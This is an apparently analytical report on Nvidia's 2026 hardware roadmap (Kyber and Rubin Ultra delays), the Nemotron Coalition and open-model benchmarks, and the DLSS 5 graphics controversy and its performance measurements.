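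Going back to cables would be difficult because, according to the same analysis, a rack with 144 GPUs would need more than 20,000 of them. That figure probably counts single wires, since 10,368 lanes with two wires each make 20,736. Counted in pairs, the total would still be about twice that of the NVL72. The stopgap would have kept the familiar Oberon racks, but *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that customers objected to it. According to 龙, cloud companies disliked its odd layout and the work of maintaining it.

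The claim that Rubin Ultra will have two dies instead of four may matter most to buyers. In 2025 Nvidia advertised 100 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic for the four-die version. At half that, a two-die version would match the 50 petaflops Nvidia advertises for the ordinary Rubin GPU, so it would mainly be a memory upgrade. With half of the planned 1 TB, it would have about 1.8 times Rubin's memory, which would help with long contexts but do little for training.

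Nvidia denied the delay. *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (Mujtaba, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its "chip roadmap is intact", and *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia called its product roadmap unchanged. The second denial is stronger because a product roadmap should include the rack. A chip roadmap can be intact while a rack is late, and Nvidia could sell a two-die chip as Rubin Ultra without changing the name or the year.

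Nine days after the posts, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the reports about Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Kerravala reports that on the November earnings call, Nvidia again scheduled Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Because Rubin Ultra also fits into Oberon, Nvidia could meet both dates, and keep the roadmap "on track" in Kress's words, without shipping any Kyber racks in 2027.

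东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nvidia's earnings call, says that co-packaged optics had entered volume production. The summary lists this under Nvidia's networking business, so it most likely refers to switches between racks. Volume production is encouraging for optical NVLink, which uses similar parts, but it doesn't show that an optical NVLink switch is ready.

On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing system for orbital data centres that it is developing with SpaceX. Despite its name, the system is a compact, 72-GPU version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, so the announcement is not evidence that the 144-GPU Kyber rack is on time.

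SemiAnalysis was right earlier about Rubin's lower memory bandwidth and apparently also about the 16-chip LPX tray. This record, the plausible cause and Nvidia's narrow first reply make a Kyber delay more likely than not.

The damage to Nvidia may be modest. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan did not expect the delay to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or market dominance. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up for Kyber by selling many more Oberon racks. But it also thinks AMD's MI500X and a coming Google TPU could link more chips into one group than Rubin Ultra can, which would weaken one of Nvidia's main advantages in serving large models.

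### Nvidia's record on earlier dates

| Product | Date Nvidia gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | Late 2024 | First racks shipped in 2024, but early customers had months of trouble with them |
| GB300 NVL72 | Second half of 2025 | Shipped in 2025 |
| Rubin CPX | End of 2026 | Nvidia turned to LPX instead |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Second half of 2026 | Shipped by October 2026, with less bandwidth than announced |
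| Kyber rack | Second half of 2027 | 2028, according to SemiAnalysis |

Nvidia usually ships a new GPU in the year it promised, but the finished product can differ from what it announced. Its launches went best when it put a new chip into a rack that its suppliers already knew how to build. The GB200, the first chip in the Oberon rack, had the hardest launch.

By that standard, Rubin Ultra will probably ship in an Oberon rack in late 2027, possibly as a smaller chip than Nvidia first described. The Kyber rack looks unlikely to ship in 2027. If it slips to 2028, it will arrive in the same year as Feynman, and Nvidia won't have a year to fix the rack's problems while using a more familiar chip.

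Feynman in 2028 is less certain than Rubin Ultra in 2027, because the chip combines a new manufacturing process, stacked dies, custom memory and a new CPU. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance of all four being ready would be about two in three. Nvidia can improve those odds by starting with copper racks, and Patel and colleagues' version of the roadmap includes a Feynman NVL72 in the old Oberon design. The NVL1152 needs all four plus a working Kyber midplane and optical NVLink in volume, so it could easily arrive a year or more after the first Feynman chips.

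Huang's resignation should have little effect on these dates, since a processor takes years to design and work on both generations is well under way. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown it can carry out its existing plans without him, but has not shown who will decide what comes after them.

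## The Nemotron Coalition for open models

At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia also announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that plan to develop open models together. The coalition is named after Nemotron, Nvidia's own series of language models. In its roadmap, Nvidia assumes that more and more customers will need racks to run AI models, and the coalition could help create such customers.

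In its press release, Nvidia (2026) named eight founding members of the coalition. Their first project was a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not gone through post-training. Nvidia would develop it with the French company Mistral AI and train it on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting out its systems. The other members would help with post-training, and the Nemotron 4 series would be built on the result.

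| Founding member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Develops the base model with Nvidia |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Multimodal abilities |
| Cursor | Coding tool | Performance requirements and test data from real use |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use, long tasks and evaluation |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience in developing models |
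| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Models for Indian languages | Voice and language coverage |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and training tools | Data |

Only Nvidia and Mistral have clearly defined roles. The release says that members "may contribute" data, tests, research and experts, and will keep developing their own models. It gives no budget, model size or release date.

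### What counts as open

People usually call a model open if they can download its weights, but a developer can release much more than that.

| What the developer releases | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own hardware and train it further |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or train other models on it |
| Methods and training environments | Repeat or adapt the training |
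| A permissive licence | Use, change and sell the results legally |

By this standard, Nvidia is among the more open developers. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the company published the weights, training data, training recipes and reinforcement learning environments for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model of 2026. The licence, OpenMDW 1.1, allows commercial use. Mistral, by contrast, planned a custom licence for its newest large model.

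Nvidia promised that the coalition's model would be "open sourced", which is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the best known, requires enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build a similar system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none met this requirement. Nemotron 4 could still meet it, but publishing some of the training data would not be enough.

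### Why a chip company gives models away

The developer of a closed model decides which chips the model runs on, and some of the largest developers, such as Google and Amazon, design their own chips. Anyone can run an open model, including hospitals, banks and small cloud companies that don't design chips. Most of them will buy or rent Nvidia GPUs or LPX racks.

Outside observers mostly see the coalition as Turing Post does, as an attempt to get open AI development to happen on Nvidia's computing power and tools. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) describes a free chemistry dataset that Nvidia released in November as a loss leader for its hardware, and lists the research centres Argonne, Jülich and RIKEN among the first users. Jülich is a weak example because its JUPITER supercomputer already used Nvidia chips. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*,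 connects Nvidia's latest models with falling prices for rented GPUs in Asia, and says the company wants customers to run models locally rather than on rented GPUs.

Giving models away is also cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs for about two months. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that such GPUs cost $1.84 to $2.36 an hour each, which would put the cost of the run at $11–14 million. Staff, data and failed experiments can easily cost many times more. But at a gross margin of 75%, even a programme costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it raised sales by $1.3 billion, which is 0.3% of the revenue Nvidia expects this fiscal year.

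This doesn't fully explain why Nvidia makes its own models, because other companies' open models also create demand for GPUs and cost Nvidia nothing. One advantage is that Nvidia can design its own models around its hardware. It recommends running Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, its 4-bit format. The model's 550 billion parameters take up about 1,100 GB at 16 bits but only around 300 GB in NVFP4, so they fit on two Rubin GPUs rather than needing at least four. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) measured almost no loss of quality, scoring the model 47.7 in NVFP4 and 48.2 at 16 bits. A chip that doesn't support NVFP4 would need larger weights or a conversion.

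Amazon seems to have the same idea. It released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips. An open model can therefore lead customers away from Nvidia as well as towards it, which gives Nvidia another reason to offer one.

### An answer to China, and a rival to customers

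Another explanation is political. Chinese companies release many of the best open models, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the models' low prices and open weights make them easy to adopt. Companies and governments that don't want to depend on Chinese models need an alternative. In the coalition's launch release, Reflection AI's chief executive, Misha Laskin, called openness and collaboration "deeply American values".

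Nvidia changes this argument to suit its audience. In October, Kari Briski, the Nvidia vice president responsible for open models, offered Nemotron to Europeans as something they could adapt with local data and run on infrastructure they control (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). In Washington on 1 December, she said that open models were essential to American leadership, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*. The coalition itself is not purely American, since it includes French, German and Indian companies. Nvidia's interest in selling hardware to every country that wants its own AI explains both statements better than loyalty to any one country does.

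Nvidia also risks competing with customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which use a great deal of its hardware. An AI investor told Axios that open models could eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave the two labs with the rest. Nemotron already competes with OpenAI on a small scale. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the biotech company Lila Sciences trained a Nemotron model to design recipes for quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), and that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 61% accuracy and cost much less to run.

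Labs that sell closed models have more to lose from open models than Nvidia does. If a customer switches to an open model, the lab loses the whole sale, but the new model still needs chips to run on. Nvidia would lose hardware sales only if the open model ran on a rival's chips, or if it needed much less computing and customers didn't use the savings to run it more.

### No joint model by December 2026

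The coalition had apparently not released a joint model by early December. On December 1, Nvidia (2026) announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the new series, would come out in early 2027. Nvidia promised tokens "5x faster" but named no baseline in its summary, and 杨 gives the figure as up to five times. Nvidia plans to follow Super with Ultra, for harder tasks, and Lightning, a cheaper version.

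Nvidia did release several other Nemotron models during the year.

| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | Released in June |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 9 billion | Released |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 3 billion | Released |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 billion | Not stated | Due in mid-December |
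| Nemotron 4 Super | Not stated | Not stated | Due in early 2027 |

The three released models in the table are under the OpenMDW 1.1 licence, according to Nvidia's (2026) description of Ultra, its page for Lightning, and Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a repackaged version of Bolt.

The coalition deserves little credit for Ultra. Nvidia (2025) announced the model three months before the coalition existed, and the company says development ran from December 2025 to April 2026.

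The coalition has gained members, mainly security companies. 杨 lists Databricks and CrowdStrike as participants in Nemotron 4, and ReversingLabs and Veracode as new members. No founder is reported to have left. 杨 names only Mistral and Perplexity from the original eight, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

Meanwhile, two founding members released their own large open models. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling and later Inkling 2 Small. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* gives Inkling's size as 975 billion parameters. Mistral presented Large 4 in early October and released its weights later that month. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, so this is probably not the base model that the company was to train with Nvidia on DGX Cloud. The launch release had allowed for such independent work, but Nemotron 4 will have to compete with models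 from companies helping to build it.

### How Nemotron compares with the best open models

Nemotron 3 Ultra was the strongest American open-weight model when it came out in June. It scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and office work. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39.2, and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, scored 53.9. Artificial Analysis ran the test in partnership with Nvidia, so the test was not fully independent.

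The model has since lost its lead. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* gives it 12 points on the current, harder version of the index, half the median of 24 for large open models. The drop from 47.7 mostly reflects the new scale, but the comparison with the median is fair. In early December, MiniCPM5, a model from the Chinese group OpenBMB with only 15 billion parameters, scored 11.

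Nemotron 3 Ultra is still fast, taking 4.7 minutes per task on the index, compared with a median of 14.2 for similar models. Its outputs are short, and it combines ordinary attention with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of a KV cache. This design suits agents with long contexts. But finishing early saves little time if the answer is wrong, and Ultra now gets very little right on the hardest tests.

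One of these is Terminal-Bench Science, in which agents do scientific work through a command line. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and the other models in this table, except Nemotron, whose result comes from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Developer | Tie to the coalition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | None | 35.7% |
| Ergo | Amazon | None | 21.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | Founding member | 3.1% |
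| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Founding member | 2.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Nvidia leads the coalition | 0.0% |

The test exaggerates the differences because it is so hard. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Amazon measured 77.9% for Kimi, 74.2% for Ergo, 67.3% for Inkling and 59.1% for Mistral. Amazon has an interest in these results, but EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo also leads the American models on the Agent Arena Index, another ranking, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. So one coalition member is close to having the best American open model, though not through the coalition's joint work. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 is the best open model built in the West, but Amazon's results don't fit that claim.

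Even the best open models are behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It takes an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time, and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

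These numbers grow by one each day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Raschka's results for earlier models range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so the gap shows no obvious sign of closing for good.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, but not to questions they have never seen. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

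Nemotron 4 would have to outperform Ergo to become the best American open model, and stronger competitors may well exist by early 2027. Nvidia could still succeed commercially with a somewhat weaker but much faster model, since many companies want agents for routine work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many such tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

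### Safety and control

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. So far this is a small worry with Nemotron, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack could download a much more capable model. It would be a greater worry if Nemotron 4 were as good at coding as Nvidia promises. Security companies are also contributing their knowledge to it, and knowing how to find software weaknesses helps attackers as well as defenders.

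Nvidia's main answer is Model Risk Bench, a set of tests it announced with Nemotron 4. Contributors include Microsoft, Cisco and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, according to 杨. Companies can use the tests to check a model for security problems, bias and leaks of private data before deploying it. This helps a careful company choose and adjust a model, but it does nothing about a user who wants the model to cause harm. Mistral instead held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks while security experts and government authorities tested the model. A delay like that at least lets a developer find dangerous abilities while it can still decide not to publish.

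The coalition's case for openness is mostly about control. Laskin wants the foundation of AI to be accessible worldwide and "not controlled by a few", and Briski stresses that companies can train Nemotron further while keeping their data on their own machines. A company that has downloaded the weights also doesn't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw the model or raise its price. It is harder for the company to stop depending on Nvidia's hardware, especially if it chose a model that runs best in Nvidia's own number format.

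## DLSS 5 and the dispute over AI-altered game graphics

Nvidia made graphics chips for games long before it sold AI racks, so Huang's keynote also covered DLSS 5, software that uses generative AI to change how a video game looks. In a press release from Nvidia (2026), Huang called it "the GPT moment for graphics."

DLSS 5 runs on the graphics card in a player's computer. Nvidia planned it for the GeForce RTX 50 series, which uses Blackwell chips, so it does not depend on Vera Rubin.

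### What earlier versions did

Nvidia introduced deep learning super sampling (DLSS) in 2018 to make games run faster. A game draws dozens of frames per second, and each frame takes longer to draw at higher resolutions. With a DLSS feature called Super Resolution, the graphics card can draw a smaller image and use a neural network to enlarge it. Later versions added Frame Generation, in which a neural network creates frames in addition to those the game draws.

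Nvidia says that DLSS 4.5, from January 2026, uses AI to draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. The number works out if the game draws a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of six:

1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24

These methods approximate an image that the game could have rendered with more time, so a developer can check the result against a real full-resolution frame. DLSS 5 instead changes the lighting and materials in the finished image, so there is no correct frame from the game to compare the result with.

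### How DLSS 5 processes a frame

1. The game engine, the software that runs the game's 3D world, draws the frame with the artists' shapes, textures and lights.
2. If Super Resolution is on, it enlarges the image to the resolution of the screen.
3. DLSS 5 receives the colours of the frame and its motion vectors, which record how far and in which direction things have moved since the previous frame.
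4. The network recognises things like skin, hair, fabric and light sources in the image, and changes how light falls on them and passes through them.
5. The card shows the altered image.

Nvidia calls this "3D-guided neural rendering", but the network receives the 3D scene only as a picture. The inputs Nvidia lists don't include object shapes, material names or lamp positions. The network has learned to estimate such things from the image. If a lamp is behind the camera, the network has to infer it from the light on visible surfaces, and it could get this wrong. It also has no information about why something looks the way it does, such as whether a character is pale because she is ill or because realistic skin would have taken too long to draw.

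DLSS 5 always gives the same output for the same input, unlike ordinary image generators, which give a different picture each time and would make a face in a game change constantly. That alone would not prevent flicker, because consecutive frames differ slightly whenever something moves, and a small change in the input could cause a large change in the output. Nvidia says the motion vectors keep the image stable but doesn't explain how. The usual method is to shift the previous result along the vectors and use it as a guide for the new one. The network also works on one frame at a time, whereas many video generators process frames in batches, which in a game would mean waiting for later frames before showing the first.

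Developers have several ways to limit the changes:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | Selects one of several networks with different looks, for the whole game or for single scenes |
| Structure intensity | Sets the strength of fine effects, such as reflections and small shadows |
| Tone intensity | Sets the strength of changes to overall light and colour; at zero, the game's own colours remain |
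| Automatic masks | Strengthen or weaken the effect on kinds of objects, such as characters |
| Masks from the game engine | Do the same for particular props or single pixels |

Players can only turn DLSS 5 on or off.

### The March demonstration

Nvidia showed DLSS 5 in Resident Evil Requiem, Starfield, Hogwarts Legacy, EA Sports FC and its own Zorah technology demo. Digital Foundry, an outlet that analyses game graphics, also tried it in Assassin's Creed Shadows and Oblivion Remastered. According to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026), Digital Foundry called the results for environments, materials and foliage "astonishing", but noticed some visual errors and questioned whether players and developers want Nvidia's idea of photorealism.

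The demonstration needed two RTX 5090s, Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, one to run the game and the other to run only DLSS 5. Nvidia says it made DLSS 5 five times faster over the next six months. If that refers to the time the network takes, later measurements imply that the March version needed about 40 milliseconds per 4K frame, which would have limited it to about 25 frames per second even with a card to itself.

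### Did DLSS 5 change the faces?

According to The Decoder, many players described the altered faces as a generic AI filter that destroys the developers' artistic intent. The disputed faces included that of Grace, a character in Resident Evil Requiem. *I pixel-peeped DLSS 5*, in Tom's Guide, suggests that such faces may cause the unease people can feel at hyper-realistic AI images, and attributes much of it to the cinematic lighting.

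Nvidia replied that DLSS 5 leaves a game's geometry, textures and materials unchanged, that developers can adjust it and that nobody has to use it. The first point is true of the game's files but doesn't settle the argument, because players see the picture, not the 3D model. People judge the shape of a face largely from its shading, so a darker shadow under a cheekbone can look like a different cheekbone. TweakTown's *NVIDIA announces DLSS 5, which leverages AI to generate 'photoreal' graphics* similarly says that light, shadow and colour can make the same character model look almost completely different. Grace's face can therefore look different even if her model is exactly as Capcom, the game's developer, made it.

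The word "generic" also has a plausible technical basis. Nvidia says generative models learn lighting from the physical world. Where the game's image lacks detail, the network has to fill in what was typical in its training data. If it does this to every face, the faces may become more alike.

Nvidia's better argument is that the original image is already a compromise. A game has about 16 milliseconds to draw a frame, while a film studio can spend minutes or hours on one, so developers replace strands of hair with simpler shapes and leave out the layers that give skin its depth. Nvidia says DLSS 5 restores what developers had to remove, bringing a game closer to what its artists wanted. This is convincing for hair that looks like plastic but much less so for a face whose artist chose flat light on purpose, and the network can't distinguish the two cases from the image alone. The argument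 therefore depends on artists having enough control and being the ones who use it.

Nvidia's launch release for DLSS 5 quotes enthusiastic statements from Todd Howard of Bethesda, Jun Takeuchi of Capcom and Charlie Guillemot of Vantage Studios. They gave these statements before the backlash, and they are executives, so their support doesn't show whether the artists who designed the characters' faces agreed. Takeuchi also said that at Capcom every shadow and texture is "crafted with intention", which is what the critics were trying to protect.

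Nvidia replied more fully in July at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. It presented the developers' tools as a way for artists to "direct the final frame", according to *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists* (Mujtaba, 2026). By the September launch, Nvidia was itself describing realism as a creative decision.

### The basketball players in NBA 2K27

NBA 2K27, the first game with official support, is a useful test because it depicts real people's faces. The developer, Visual Concepts, scanned the athletes, so it had a clear idea of how each face should look. Senior producer Peter Kavic says the studio matched the overall tone to its existing art direction, then used a mask to adjust the effect on characters pixel by pixel to respect the players' likeness.

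Nvidia says the network gave Cade Cunningham warmer-looking skin, more defined hair and tighter shadows along his neck and collar, and gave Tyrese Haliburton shadows under his nose and chin and in the folds of his arm sleeve. The company says the scanned shapes of the faces stayed the same.

Reviewers mostly liked the result. Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* calls the upgrade subtle, with more texture in the skin, and says the models look almost like plastic mannequins without it. DSOGaming also found that the players look plastic and the crowd flat when DLSS 5 is off. Nvidia's promise about unchanged textures therefore means little in practice, because the skin on the screen has new detail even though the texture files may be the same.

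The developer of NBA 2K27 approved the change, so the charge that Nvidia overrode the artists is wrong for this game. But NBA 2K27 is about the easiest case, because its makers want it to look like a television broadcast and anyone can compare Haliburton's face with a photograph. Grace is fictional, so her face can only be judged against what her designers intended.

The charge fits unofficial versions much better. Modders, who alter games without the developer's involvement, have added DLSS 5 to many other games. No artist has chosen a model or masked a face in those games, although the player has chosen to install the mod. Tom's Guide's *I tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 on a mid-range gaming laptop* describes DLSS 5 as fantastic in photorealistic games and weird in stylised ones, as you would expect from a network trained to make things look real.

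### Release in September 2026

Nvidia released DLSS 5 on 3 September, slightly ahead of the autumn date it had promised, for all RTX 50 cards and laptops and for its GeForce Now streaming service. By 24 November it was also available in Hogwarts Legacy, War Thunder and Where Winds Meet, according to Nvidia's *Featured News*. Of the four games that had DLSS 5 by then, two were among the 15 Nvidia had named in March. Resident Evil Requiem was on the March list but was not one of the four.

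The main problem at launch was speed. TechSpot's *Testing DLSS 5's Real Performance (No 6X Frame Gen)* measured NBA 2K27 without generated frames:

| Card | Time DLSS 5 adds per frame at 4K | Frames per second at 4K | Time DLSS 5 adds per frame at 1440p | Frames per second at 1440p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 7.9 ms | 76 | 3.6 ms | 134 |
| RTX 5080 | 13.7 ms | 53 | 6.1 ms | 102 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 17.0 ms | 44 | 7.8 ms | 86 |
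| RTX 5070 | 22.1 ms | 33 | 10.2 ms | 67 |
| RTX 5060, low settings | 37.8 ms | 21 | 16.9 ms | 46 |

At 4K without DLSS 5, the RTX 5090 reached 192 frames per second and the RTX 5080 reached 185. Turning DLSS 5 on cut those rates by 60% and 71%. A game running at 60 frames per second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. At 4K, the RTX 5070 Ti and the slower cards take longer than that to run DLSS 5 alone, so they can't reach 60 frames per second with it on, whatever the other settings.

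Players usually offset slow effects by lowering the game's rendering resolution and letting Super Resolution enlarge the image, but this hardly helps with DLSS 5, which works on the enlarged image. On an RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p, lowering the rendering resolution raised the frame rate only from 46 to 50 fps. The time DLSS 5 takes depends almost entirely on the graphics card and the number of pixels on the screen. TechSpot found that DLSS 5 took 2.2 times as long at 4K as at 1440p, close to the 2.25-fold difference in pixel count.

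Other reviews reported frame-rate losses from about 40% to 73%, the highest from PC Gamer's *I've found DLSS 5 can slash frame rates by up to 73%* (2026), on an RTX 5080. The added time per frame is a better measure than the percentage, which depends on how fast the game ran without DLSS 5. Digital Foundry measured a 51% loss on the RTX 5090 at 4K, according to Notebookcheck, compared with TechSpot's 60%, but its added time of 8.3 milliseconds is nearly the same as TechSpot's. DSOGaming's drop from 176 to 108 frames per second at 1440p added 3.6 milliseconds, the same as TechSpot's figure.

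Engadget's result doesn't fit. The site reports a drop from 240 to 150 frames per second at 4K on an RTX 5090, which would add only 2.5 milliseconds per frame. Its frame rates probably include generated frames. If two of every three frames were generated, the game itself went from 80 to 50 frames per second, and the added time would be 7.5 milliseconds per rendered frame.

Nvidia's benchmarks include generated frames. The company advertised up to 370 frames per second at 4K on an RTX 5090, but five of every six frames were generated. The game itself was running at about 62 frames per second, close to the 62.7 that Digital Foundry measured. Generated frames make motion look smoother, but the game doesn't respond to the player any faster.

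### A faster model in October

Nvidia announced a new model on 13 October, in *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026), and NBA 2K27 received it three days later. Nvidia says the model has 24% fewer parameters, takes half as long to run and uses 20% less graphics memory. TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* found it nearly twice as fast across the RTX 50 series, with little change in image quality.

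DLSS 5 takes up only part of the time needed to produce each frame, so by Amdahl's law the game speeds up by less than DLSS 5 does. Based on the September measurements, an RTX 5090 at 4K would go from 76 to about 109 frames per second, which matches Nvidia's claim of a 1.4-fold gain in the game. An RTX 5080 would go from 53 to about 82, which is comfortably playable but still less than half of the 185 frames per second it reaches with DLSS 5 off.

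Nvidia also plans to support the older RTX 40 cards. Modders have already run DLSS 5 on cards as old as the RTX 20 series, so it never strictly required an RTX 50 card. But DLSS 5 computes in FP8, which only the RTX 40 and 50 series support in hardware, and modders had to switch it to a 16-bit format on older cards. Even an RTX 3090 is only about as fast in many games as an RTX 5070, which ran the September version poorly.
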